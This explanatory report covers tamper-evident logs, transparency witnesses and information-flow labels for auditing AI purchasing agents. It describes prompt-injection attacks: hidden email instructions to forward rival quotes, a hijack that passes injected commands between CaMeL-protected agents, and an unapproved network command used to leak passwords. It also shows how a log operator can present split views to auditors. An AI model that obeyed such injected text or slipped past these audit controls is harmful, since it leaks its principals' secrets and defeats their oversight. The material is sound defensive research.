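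The EDPB does not promise that any of these methods satisfies the law. It advises against putting encrypted or hashed personal data on a blockchain, prefers entries that only prove that data held outside the blockchain existed, and recommends other technology where such strong protection against changes isn't necessary. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) says it did not adopt requests to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant.

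Readable details can also identify people. If Agent Flight Recorder logged a call to a tool named "sick_leave_lookup" at 10:02, destroying the payload's key would not remove that line. Who holds the leftover data may also matter. Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* explains that the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation treat the same data as anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each has to identify someone. A leftover commitment might be anonymous for a stranger but not for an auditor who once opened it and kept the random value.

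Sharif's draft instead replaces the deleted record with a "tombstone", which gives the reason for the deletion and keeps the original record's hash. The draft recommends also keeping the plain hash of the full content, if the record had one, so someone who can guess a short message could still confirm it after the record is deleted. Tombstones also weaken the chain, because the next entry contains the original record's hash and the checking software has to accept the hash stored in the tombstone instead of computing one. Nothing in the chain then protects the tombstone's other fields, and a manager could replace an inconvenient acceptance with a tombstone that cites the GDPR. An auditor would see that a record had been deleted but would need other evidence that the deletion was justified.

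In Agent Flight Recorder, destroying the key to one event achieves nothing while the batch key survives, because the recorder can compute the event's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the company to destroy or replace the batch key. But that also achieves nothing while the master secret survives, because the master secret can regenerate the batch key. A separate random key for each event would avoid the problem, but would add about 32 bytes per event, and whoever holds those keys would have to protect and back them up.

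### Which properties a sealed log secures

Of the five properties a record needs to count as evidence, a sealed log secures one well. It shows that entries are unaltered, provided someone outside the operator's control holds a root hash from when they were written. Attribution is only partly secure, because a signature identifies the software that wrote an entry but not necessarily the person or agent behind the action. The entries stay intelligible only while the keys and stored messages survive, and the company that holds them can destroy them without invalidating any hash in the log.

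A sealed log can't show that its entries were true when the harness wrote them, since a commitment protects a false limit as firmly as a real one. Designers' claims differ most on completeness. *Mandato* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions against signed permissions, claims that an auditor can verify a log's completeness without trusting the operator. This is true for entries removed after sealing, but no log can reveal an action that never reached it. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. As future work, they suggest routing every tool call through a gateway on hardware that can prove which software it is running, so that an operator could not bypass the recorder unnoticed.

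*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves formally that no check of a log's entries, signatures and roots can rule out such an omission. The paper also concludes that a log can establish a breach more easily than compliance. One authenticated acceptance at $20,500, together with a complete list of the limits the manufacturer had granted, proves that the buyer's agent exceeded its authority, but the absence of such an acceptance from the log doesn't prove that the agent stayed within it.

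## Transparency logs and outside witnesses

A transparency log is an append-only log that lets outsiders check that its operator shows everyone the same history. An ordinary sealed log doesn't allow this check, so its operator can keep two versions, each with correct hashes, and show them to different readers. When Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder, neither the hash chain nor the Merkle trees detected the second version.

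### Split views

Suppose a specialist firm runs the manufacturer's agent and keeps its log, and a mistake by the firm lets the agent pay $20,500 for the pumps. The manufacturer has already seen its $20,000 limit in entry 1 of the log. To hide the mistake, the firm builds a second log with a limit of $21,000 in entry 1, recomputes the hashes and signs the new root. It gives this version to the auditor, who concludes that the manufacturer authorised the purchase.

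This is a split view. Each log passes every check that one reader can make alone. The manufacturer and the auditor would notice the difference if they compared roots for the same number of entries, but they can do this only if both have kept such a root and one of them thinks to ask.

### Consistency proofs

Adding entries to a log changes its root even if nobody touched the old entries, so a reader can't check the old entries just by comparing today's root with last week's. A consistency proof shows that today's log begins with all of last week's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

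Suppose the manufacturer saved the root when the log had four entries. That root, H1234, is the hash that covers entries 1 to 4. The log now has eight entries and a new root. To prove that the first four are unchanged, the firm supplies a single hash, H5678, which covers entries 5 to 8. The manufacturer joins H1234 with H5678, hashes the pair and compares the result with the new root. If the firm has altered entry 1 since then, the result won't match the new root.

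One hash is enough here because the four old entries fill half of the tree. A proof from three entries to eight needs four hashes. The manufacturer uses H12 and H3 to rebuild the old root, then combines them with H4 and H5678 to compute the new one. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, states that the proof for a log of n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, plus one. For 1,048,576 entries, the maximum is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

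However, a consistency proof only compares what a reader saw earlier with what the same reader sees now. The dishonest firm can extend both of its logs and issue valid proofs for each. To catch the firm, someone has to compare what different readers see.

### Monitors and witnesses

A monitor reads every new entry in a log, looks for entries that shouldn't be there and checks that the entries produce the published root. A witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Because witnesses don't read entries, outsiders can guard against split views even when the log's contents are kept secret from them.

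A witness learns how many entries the log has, because the proof depends on that number. The manufacturer therefore shouldn't choose the supplier as a witness for its log.

One witness's signature means only that the operator has not shown that witness two conflicting versions. For stronger protection, readers can agree on a list of n witnesses and accept a root only if at least k of them have signed it. A split view then needs k signatures on each version. Since an honest witness signs only one version, at least 2k − n witnesses must collude with the operator:

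| Signatures required, out of five witnesses | Witnesses that must collude | Witnesses offline that would stop the log |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

With a threshold of two, the operator can show one version to two witnesses and the other to two different witnesses, and all four will sign honestly. The same can happen at any threshold if the manufacturer and the auditor rely on lists of witnesses with no member in common.

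Readers can also exchange roots with each other, which is called gossip. A-SIT, an Austrian centre for information security, covers gossip, witnesses and blockchains in its survey of defences against split views. Sigsum, an open-source log design, has witnesses built in, so readers don't have to organise the exchange.

### Certificate Transparency

The main evidence on transparency logs comes from the web. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to the site's address. Organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates. A browser generally accepts a certificate for any address from any authority it trusts.

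In July 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. The interception became public in late August, after a user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the authorities that Google used. Most other companies had no such protection and no way to find out that a false certificate in their name existed. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt in September.

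Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency. The IETF published the first version in June 2013 as RFC 6962, in its numbered series of technical documents. The system works as follows:

1. The authority sends each new certificate to several public logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed receipt, which in the original design is a promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours.
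3. The website presents the receipts along with its certificate.
4. The browser rejects a certificate that has too few receipts.
5. Website owners, or monitors working for them, search the logs for certificates they didn't request.

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires receipts from two logs for certificates valid for up to 180 days and from three logs for longer ones. At least two different operators must run these logs. To hide a false certificate from the public and still have Chrome accept it, an attacker needs the help, or the stolen keys, of a certificate authority and two log operators.

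The logs are nearly complete because the browser's refusal in step 4 makes an unlogged certificate almost useless. Agents' logs usually lack such a rule, so a message still works even if the harness leaves it out of the log.

Certificate Transparency has not solved the problem of split views, in which a log's operator shows different readers different histories. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this in RFC 9162, which defines the second version, and conclude that readers have to trust each log. An earlier IETF draft said that comparing roots would detect split views efficiently, but the published RFC calls this kind of comparison, known as gossip, an area of research and doesn't define a method for it. Certificate Transparency is therefore strong evidence that monitors and compulsory receipts work, but much weaker evidence that witnesses do.

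### What the logs have caught and how they have failed

Ayer's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) reports that the logs have led browser makers to stop trusting several certificate authorities. A more recent case shows how much depends on someone reading the logs. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that, between February 2024 and August 2025, an authority called Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public Cloudflare service. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them. Fina, quoted in iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*, said that the certificates were internal tests with a wrongly entered address and that it had published them in the logs as usual. The evidence was thus public for up to a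 year and a half before outsiders alerted Cloudflare.

The logs have also failed. In June 2021 Ayer's monitor computed a root from the first 65,569,149 entries of a log called Yeti 2022, and it didn't match the root the operator had signed. A single bit in the hash of one entry had flipped before the signing, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray. The operator couldn't correct the hash without contradicting its signed root, and it had no practical way to find a certificate that matched the wrong hash, so it closed the log to new entries.

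Seven logs had failed before Yeti 2022. None of those failures affected web users, because each certificate has receipts from several logs and a website can always get a new certificate. A company, however, can't rerun a negotiation to replace a damaged record. If agents' records must survive the compromise of one log, Kühlewind and Birkholz advise registering them in several and checking that the logs agree.

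Other failures came from software and management. Hurst (2016), in *November 2015 Google ‘pilot’ and ‘aviator’ logged 3 certs with invalid signatures*, traced the three entries with invalid signatures to a bug in Google's own logs. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, points out that several important logs have missed their deadline for adding certificates. Agents can finish a negotiation in minutes, so a promise to log its result within 24 hours would be poor protection even if the operator kept it.

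### How operators run the logs in 2026

A newer design, Static CT, removes that delay because the operator adds the certificate to the log before issuing the receipt. It also stores the log as plain files of up to 256 entries or hashes each, which ordinary web storage can deliver without a database. Aas writes that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, spent nearly a million dollars a year on its old logs. Feisty Duck, a security newsletter, reports that Tuscolo, the first static log, costs about $10,000 a year, though the two figures may not cover the same volume. Let's Encrypt has since shut down its old logs and runs only static ones. At Tuscolo's price, a trade association could afford a shared log for its members' agents.

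Nobody is obliged to keep old logs forever. In *DigiCert*, Roos (2026) announced that the certificate authority would switch off a group of old logs on 4 June 2026. *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs* (Valsorda, 2025) describes a prototype for storing such logs with the Internet Archive, built because Google's copies were not a permanent solution. Few people need a certificate's log entry after it expires, but a dispute over a contract can begin years after the sale, so a log for agents needs an agreed retention period and someone to pay for it.

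Google now wants to build logging into the certificate itself. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) explains that quantum-resistant certificates need much larger signatures, which would slow connections. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that avoids much of this slowdown by making public logging part of issuing the certificate. Chrome also plans to recognise organisations that keep a copy of an authority's log and sign its state, which is close to what a witness does. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome Unveils Plan For Quantum-Safe HTTPS Certificates* gives the first quarter of 2027 as the start of public deployment. The deployment could provide the large-scale evidence on outside signers that Certificate Transparency lacks.

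### What a public log reveals

A log that lets a company find false certificates in its name also lets strangers find its genuine ones. Companies often name internal machines after their purpose, and any supplier who saw a certificate for "pump-tender.manufacturer.example" could infer that a purchase was coming. Laurie and colleagues warn that such names can also reveal what software a machine runs, which helps attackers choose their targets.

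Engineers at the IETF drafted rules for replacing the private part of a name with a question mark, so the log would contain only "?.manufacturer.example". The rules never became a standard. Hiding names also weakens monitoring, because outsiders, like those who alerted Cloudflare, can no longer see which site a false certificate imitates. Companies instead use a wildcard certificate, which covers all their machines without naming any, or run a private authority that only their own computers trust.

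Agents would raise the same problem. The name "urgent-pump-buyer" would reveal as much as the machine's name does, and a readable permission to spend up to $20,000 would reveal the spending limit.

### Hiding which entries exist

Messaging services have found a better way to hide names. These services give users each other's public keys, so a service could give Alice a false key for Bob and read what she sends him. With key transparency, the service logs its directory of keys, and Bob can check which key it lists for him. A readable directory would give spammers every user's address, but CONIKS, a design Marcela Melara and colleagues published in 2015, avoids this.

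In CONIKS, the service computes each entry's position in the tree from the user's name with a verifiable random function. This works like a hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute, but anyone can check the result with an accompanying proof. A spammer therefore can't work out where to look for Bob's entry. The entry contains a commitment to Bob's key. If Alice asks for the key, the service gives her the position with its proof, opens the commitment and supplies the hashes that link the entry to the root. If Bob has no account, the hashes prove that the directory has no entry for him.

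Proving that something is absent from an ordinary log takes more work, because the entries are in order of arrival and a reader would have to go through all of them. Easy proofs of absence would be useful for agents. If a directory has exactly one place for each agent's current permission, the manufacturer can't produce a second, more convenient limit for the same moment. The service could still show different directories to different people, known as a split view, so it needs witnesses too. Slides from an IETF (2024) meeting compare three arrangements for outside checks on key directories, all of which resist split views.

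CONIKS doesn't hide everything. The service knows every entry, and anyone allowed to look up a name can learn whether it exists and, by asking repeatedly, when its key changes. The length of the proofs also roughly reveals the number of entries, although the service can add dummy entries to inflate the apparent number. Because the service publishes new roots at fixed intervals, outsiders can't tell when within an interval a change occurred. But a supplier that could look up the buyer's permission every hour would notice a change during the talks, unless the manufacturer replaced the commitment every hour whether or not the limit had changed.

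### Proposals for agents

The most developed proposal is SCITT, which the IETF published as a proposed standard in June 2026. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) extends Certificate Transparency's approach to signed statements of any kind. They wrote it with software suppliers in mind, and Kühlewind and Birkholz want to use it for agents' records. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which checks the signature, applies its published admission rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt with an inclusion proof. Anyone who trusts the service's key can then verify the receipt offline.

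The statement can be encrypted or contain only a hash, so the manufacturer could register a commitment to its limit before the talks. The receipt would prove that the commitment existed when the service registered it, but not that the agent ever received the limit.

Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can lie or register only some of their statements. Like Chrome, they respond that readers should reject statements without a receipt. To address split views, the standard requires every reader to see the same sequence, but it leaves the method to each service and does not require receipts to include consistency proofs. It also allows a service whose signing key has been compromised to roll its log back to an earlier point. That is a reasonable way to recover from a theft, but a dishonest operator could falsely claim a theft to remove an awkward entry. Witnesses would at least notice,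 because the shortened log could not extend the last root they had signed.

A narrower proposal is AGTP-LOG, an individual draft that was due to expire on 27 November 2026. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) requires logs to accept five kinds of event: an agent's creation, suspension, reinstatement, deprecation and revocation. The log is public and must not contain secrets. The supplier could use it to check who issued the buyer's agent and whether the issuer has since revoked that agent, but the log would not contain the limit or the sale.

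Hood argues that agents can't forge or omit entries about themselves, because the platform that issues an agent's identity signs the entries. But the same platform runs the log, and nobody else may submit entries. If it sold a faulty agent, it would have a reason to delay logging the revocation. Hood recognises that a compromised platform could invent agents, backdate entries or show different readers different versions of the log, but leaves the rules for witnesses and monitors to a later version. Until those rules exist, readers have to arrange for themselves to compare the versions they see.

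The draft also contains a circular step. An agent's identifier is the hash of its identity document, and the log may accept the document only if that hash matches. But the platform must add the log's receipt to the document before computing the identifier, and the log issues the receipt only after accepting the document. Leaving the receipt out of the hash would solve the problem.

Tulpa's *Witness Service* describes a small project that directly addresses split views between agents. Each agent keeps its own hash-chained log, and an independent service records hashes and details of events, but not messages, in a shared tree. Tulpa calls this service a witness, but it runs its own log and could also present a split view, so it would need outside witnesses too.

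### What belongs in a shared log

An event belongs in a shared log if people outside the company need to check it and a suitable form of the entry gives little away:

| Event | Form in the shared log | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Creation or revocation of an agent | Readable entry under a neutral name | Counterparty, before dealing with the agent |
| Grant or change of a permission | Commitment | Auditor, in a dispute |
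| New root of a company's private log | Hash, on a fixed schedule | Auditor, and anyone else with access to the private log |
| Messages and tool calls | None | Auditor, using the private log |

Agent identities are the closest match to certificates. The supplier's harness can refuse to deal with an agent that has no receipt, just as Chrome refuses an unlogged certificate, so companies have a reason to register all of their agents. But the entries should be brief. AGTP-LOG gives every revocation a free-text reason, and one such as "exceeded its budget on pumps" would reveal too much to competitors.

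Messages don't belong in the public log, even as commitments, because each entry would still show when an exchange took place. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that the identifiers used to link an agent's records can expose the rough size of a job and who took part in it. An auditor doesn't need separate public entries for messages, because the root of the private log already covers them all.

In the example of the dishonest firm, the firm would post the root of the manufacturer's log to the shared log every hour, and witnesses would sign the shared log's own root. The manufacturer and the auditor could each check their version of the private log against the posted root, and the version with the $21,000 limit would fail. A dummy entry every hour would keep the root changing even when the agent was idle. Nobody could tell from the root alone how many entries the private log has.

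Until the first root is posted, the firm can still rewrite entries undetected, and the whole sale might take less than an hour. The supplier could close this gap by refusing any acceptance without a receipt for a root posted after the manufacturer set the limit. Every deal would then have to wait for the witnesses' signatures, and anyone watching the shared log would know from the extra root that the manufacturer's agent had just done something important.

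## Information flow control and the auditor's place in it

Information flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and enforces that label whenever the data is used. The pump manufacturer could label its $20,000 limit as readable only by itself and the auditor. The harness would then block any message to the supplier that contained the limit or drew on it. Labels can therefore prevent leaks that a log could only reveal afterwards. They also determine what the auditor may read and to whom the auditor may report it.

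Ordinary access control decides only who may open a file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, compares it to a yes-or-no gate. Once the buying agent has read the limit, access control cannot affect where the agent sends that number.

### How labels combine

The simplest confidentiality label is a list of permitted readers. Data may move only to places where every reader is on that list. If a text draws on two sources, only people on both lists may read it. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give the example of one document for A, B and C and another for B, C and D, where only B and C may read a text based on both.

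Integrity labels work in the opposite way, because they track who may have influenced the data. If A could have written one source and B the other, both could have influenced the result. The simplest version has only two labels, "trusted" and "untrusted", and a single untrusted source makes the whole result untrusted.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who may learn this? | Who may have influenced this? |
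| Classic model | Bell-LaPadula, 1973 | Biba, 1977 |
| Label of combined data | Only the readers all sources share | Every possible writer of any source |
| What the rule blocks | Secrets moving to unauthorised readers | Untrusted data steering trusted actions |

An agent needs both confidentiality and integrity labels. The supplier might write in an email that the manufacturer's finance department has raised the budget to $25,000. That sentence isn't secret, so a confidentiality rule would let the agent use it, but an integrity rule would stop the agent from changing the budget limit because of it. The real limit comes from a trusted manager, so only a confidentiality rule would stop the agent from revealing it to the supplier.

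### An auditor who may read both sides

Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov's decentralised labels, published in 1997, suit the pump sale because each company sets the rules for its own data. A label contains one or more policies, each listing an owner and the readers that owner permits. Someone may read the data only if every owner permits them to.

| Data | Manufacturer's policy permits | Supplier's policy permits | Who may read it |
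|---|---|---|---|
| The $20,000 limit | Manufacturer, auditor | (no policy) | Manufacturer, auditor |
| The $14,000 limit | (no policy) | Supplier, auditor | Supplier, auditor |
| Text drawing on both | Manufacturer, auditor | Supplier, auditor | Auditor |

The auditor can therefore read everything, while neither company can read the other's limit. Both owners only have to name the same auditor, and the rules need no special exception. But if the buying agent reads a memo that only the manufacturer and its lawyer may see, only the manufacturer may read what the agent writes afterwards, and the auditor is shut out. A company that wants an auditable agent should name the auditor on the label of every source the agent may read, and keep all other sources away from it.

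The auditor's reports have labels too. The auditor may tell the manufacturer whether its agent exceeded its authority, because the answer depends only on the sale price, which both companies know, and the manufacturer's own limit. But to find out whether the supplier's $14,000 limit leaked, the auditor has to compare that limit with what the manufacturer's agent had in its context. Only the auditor may read a report that draws on both, until the owners of the information declassify the report by deliberately releasing it to readers its label would exclude.

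Each owner can relax only its own policy. Suppose the manufacturer adds the supplier to its list of readers and the supplier changes nothing. The supplier may now read the whole report, including the $20,000 limit, but the manufacturer still may not read any of it. The companies should therefore agree before the audit to release only a short verdict, such as "leaked", "not leaked" or "undecidable". Even a verdict can reveal private information. If the auditor told both companies that the buyer's agent had exceeded its authority by paying $20,500, the supplier would learn that the limit was below that price.

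Even the negotiation depends on declassification. Once the buyer's agent has read its limit, anything it writes may reflect the limit, so its messages get the label "manufacturer, auditor". If the harness applied this rule strictly, it would block the opening offer of $17,000. The manufacturer therefore has to authorise the harness to declassify certain messages, such as those containing only a price, a quantity and a delivery date.

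### FIDES

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built FIDES to enforce labels on agents. Its main purpose is to stop prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions hidden in text that it was only supposed to read. Suppose the supplier emails a quote of $19,000, and the email also contains an instruction to forward all rival quotes. FIDES would handle it like this:

1. FIDES keeps a label for the agent's whole context. At the start, the context contains only the manufacturer's request, which FIDES treats as trusted and public.
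2. The agent calls a tool to read the email. Adding the untrusted text would make the whole context untrusted, so FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. To extract the price, the main model sends the variable to a second model, which has no tools. The hidden instruction may mislead this quarantined model but can't make it forward anything. Its answer goes into another variable, which keeps the email's label.
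4. The main model may need an answer to plan its next step. It can ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the price is below $19,500, and look at that answer alone. FIDES includes the type of answer in the label, so a policy can accept a "yes" from an untrusted source but refuse free text.
5. The main model proposes a tool call, using variable names where necessary. FIDES fills in the values with their labels and checks the call against the policy before running it.

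The check in the last step can enforce two rules. A call with serious consequences, such as placing an order, may run only if trusted data led to it. A call that sends data out may run only if every recipient is on the data's list of permitted readers. Operators can loosen these rules for particular tools, for example by letting an untrusted email supply the text of a message but not determine its recipient.

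FIDES tracks the data that goes into a message but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the buyer's agent accepts $19,000 but had walked away from $20,100, the supplier learns something about the limit from those decisions. Costa and colleagues call their guarantee explicit secrecy. They rejected a stronger guarantee, non-interference, because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. Under that rule, a negotiating agent that had read its limit could not make offers.

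### CaMeL

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, fixes the plan before the agent reads any outside data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how a privileged model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program for the whole task. A quarantined model processes untrusted text while the program runs. That text can affect which of the program's branches runs, but it can't add a step.

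The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, it checks these facts against a policy written for that tool. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, point out that such policies can express requirements that a simple comparison of labels can't, but that the protection depends on someone writing every policy correctly.

A fixed program suits a simple purchase, such as asking for a quote and accepting it if it is under $18,000. It suits a long negotiation less well, because the buyer's agent may need to respond to an argument that nobody foresaw.

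Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL raises a variable's label only in the branch that runs. If a secret causes the program to skip a change to a variable, the variable keeps its public label even though its value now reveals something about the secret. Garby and colleagues built their own harness and gave a computer-checked proof that it tracks flows through such branches correctly. The proof does not rule out small leaks through whether a run finishes.

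*CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that CaMeL's policies also apply only at one moment in a run. They can't naturally require that something eventually happen. An auditor might want such a rule, for example that every acceptance must eventually reach the log.

### Security gained and tasks lost

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, with attacks hidden in the data that the agent reads. Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic agent, both running on GPT-4o. The task figures below are averages over the four kinds of account, without attacks:

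| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 152 | 84% |
| Basic agent, with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, checks switched off | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 50% |

The attack counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly, including three for FIDES with checks. FIDES beats a basic agent under the same checks, and its lead grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model. But FIDES on GPT-4o completed about two-fifths fewer tasks than an agent with no protection. Costa and colleagues describe the loss as modest, which fits their o1 results with the checks off, where FIDES was only 6.3% behind the basic agent.

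In later tests, too, agents completed far fewer tasks when labels were checked. Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Their own agent completed about as many as CaMeL did without the checks, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. Girrens and Wang tested SPA, a system that combines a fixed plan with labels, on GPT-5.4-nano. Label checks cut successful attacks from 0.4% to zero, but also cut completed tasks from 53% to 29%.

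In that test, fixing the plan in advance stopped nearly all of the 949 attacks, and the labels stopped the last 4. Peters-Gill and colleagues found much the same when they ran CaMeL without data policies on groups of agents. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with 12.9% without CaMeL. An operator who worries only about hijacked agents might reasonably do without strict labels, but a manufacturer that wants to keep a price limit from a supplier needs them, because a fixed plan may still include a message that reveals the limit.

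The outcome also depends on how well the policies are written. *APPA* (2026) compared its own system with two set-ups of FIDES built on Microsoft's agent software. On one benchmark, under one set of test conditions, attacks got past the FIDES set-ups in 5.0–30.8% of cases. The paper limits its conclusions to these set-ups. Their policies did not cover, for example, the exact recipient of a message or a rule that an action may happen only once. In the pump sale, correct labels would not stop the agent from placing the same order twice.

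### Labels lost between agents

Protecting every agent separately does not protect the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and hijacked it. One agent correctly handled untrusted text containing a hidden command, but then included that text in its instructions for another agent. The second agent treated its instructions as trusted, so the command took effect. Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of agents has this weakness if it has a tool that returns untrusted data.

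The proposed remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels, with the labels attached to the data. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instructions. This reduced the rate of successful attacks to 0.0%, but agents also completed fewer tasks, with a smaller drop for stronger models. The separation would also help an auditor. If the manufacturer's main agent passed the supplier's claim about a $25,000 budget to a subagent, the record would show that the figure came from the supplier rather than the main agent.

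### Why labels pile up

A model mixes everything in its context, and nobody can yet trace reliably which sources shaped a particular sentence, so it is safest to assume that all of them did. Suppose the manufacturer's coordinating agent reads confidential quotes from three suppliers, each readable only by that supplier, the manufacturer and the auditor. Once the agent has read two quotes, no supplier may read anything it writes. If it then reads a web page, all its output also becomes untrusted, and it may no longer place an order. By the end of a long run, even a harmless message may have the same label as the price limit.

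Smaller contexts delay this. FIDES and CaMeL keep most outside data away from the model that plans. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a more flexible version in which a subagent reads the untrusted data and returns a labelled message that the outer agent can forward without reading. The subagent may also use tools, within the limits set by the labels on what it has read. This works as long as the outer agent can do its job without seeing the contents, but an agent choosing the best of three quotes, for example, needs to see at least the prices.

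Another approach, which Costa and colleagues mention, is to estimate which sources influenced the answer and run the model again with only those. The new answer can have a less restrictive label because the model didn't receive the other sources.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which estimates influence from a log after the agent has run. It builds a graph of how data moved through tools, memory and earlier sessions. It then compares each sensitive action with its possible sources, looking for exact copies, shared wording and similar meaning. If it finds none of these, it replaces a source with neutral text and asks a model whether the agent would still have acted the same way.

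Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own, half of which contained a flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. NeuroTaint detected 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, while their version of FIDES detected 108 and raised 106 false alarms. The F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 0.928 for NeuroTaint and 0.522 for FIDES. These results are little guide to how well FIDES works as a safeguard, because it is meant to block forbidden calls, not to work out afterwards which source influenced a call. The FIDES version also flagged nothing in four of the twenty agent frameworks, so part of the gap may come from how the researchers adapted it.

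NeuroTaint could help an auditor decide where to look, and it takes an average of a quarter of a second per step it audits. Its findings are still inferences, since a model's prediction of what an agent would have done is weaker evidence than rerunning the agent. It also needs the full text of the log, including the agent's reasoning, which many providers withhold. Ten of its 13 misses involved flows it could detect only by their meaning, where repeated rewording or long storage in memory had weakened the trace.

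SPA takes a third approach and checks the whole plan before running any of it. Its planning language has only six kinds of step, so software can follow every label through the program. If a decision depends on a secret, SPA treats everything in both branches as secret, which closes the gap that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL. SPA also stores labels with any results it keeps, so a price limit saved in March would have the same restrictions in May. However, labels still accumulate, and the label check stopped about 53% of SPA's runs before they started. Most of those plans would have used data from an untrusted source in an action that required trusted data, as happens in any purchase based on a supplier's quote.

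### A criticism of FIDES

In September 2026, Shim and colleagues wrote that FIDES relies entirely on the language model to enforce its policies, so someone who confuses the model can get around them. If they were right, FIDES would have the weakness that labels are supposed to remove.

The FIDES paper does not support this description. In its algorithm, the model only proposes a tool call. Ordinary code then checks the labels and blocks any call that violates the policy, however the model interprets the request. Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES, partly because they could not connect it to their benchmark.

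Their concern is more reasonable for some ways of using FIDES. With the checks switched off, the model decides whether to look inside a variable, and 21 attacks succeeded. FIDES also treats user messages as trustworthy, so an operator who entered the supplier's messages as user messages would undermine its integrity checks. The experiments provide little evidence about secrets, because FIDES hid data in variables only if it was untrusted, regardless of whether it was confidential.

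Shim and colleagues' own system, FlowSeal, also enforces its rules in code outside the agent's model. Summaries inherit the restrictions of every record they draw on, and the code intercepts every attempt to send or share data. In their tests, between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items leaked, and agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. But FlowSeal uses a separate model to decide whether a text is safe to release, and data leaks if that model wrongly approves it. The model sees only the protected records and the proposed text, so the other side can't argue with it directly.

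### Logging the releases

If the labels work, data can reach a forbidden reader only through a declassification, so an auditor looking for a leak should start with the declassifications. In the pump sale, the buyer's agent needs three, for its request for a price, its offer of $17,000 and its acceptance. A longer run might contain thousands of tool calls but only a few dozen declassifications, which narrows the search considerably.

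An ordinary log of outgoing messages would contain the same three texts. A log of releases also records which secrets the agent had read by then and who allowed the message to go out, which are hard to reconstruct later. Garby and colleagues criticise the FIDES option that lets yes-or-no answers and other short values past a policy, because an auditor can't tell from a run whether such a value was a harmless exception or a leak. In their own system, a programmer has to write each exception as an explicit instruction, and an exception that makes data more trusted can't also make it less secret.

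*Agent libOS* (2026) suggests what a useful log entry would contain. It ties each release to the agent, the recipient, the exact text, the versions of the sources and the policy in force, and each approval works only once. If the manufacturer approved an offer of $17,000 and the agent changed it to $17,500, the agent would need a new approval. *SafeFlow* (2026) sensibly lets a model point out passages that bear on a release, but doesn't let the model's explanation authorise the release. Only the manufacturer and the auditor should be able to read the entry, since it shows what the agent knew, and it needs the same protection against tampering as any other log entry.

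People who approve releases all day may stop reading them. Costa and colleagues mention this confirmation fatigue but did not measure it. If a manager approves 200 messages in an afternoon, an auditor can tell from the log that the manager clicked 200 times, but not whether anyone judged the contents. The auditor can still detect the habit if the log records how long each message was on the screen. It is better to have a standing rule that releases plain offers automatically, so that the manager sees only messages with free text. For the automatic releases, the log should then name the rule instead of the manager.

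Standing rules can also be wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running a common command for testing network connections. An attacker could use that command to send out passwords, and a log of human approvals would not show the leak. The harness therefore has to log everything that leaves, including what its rules classify as harmless.

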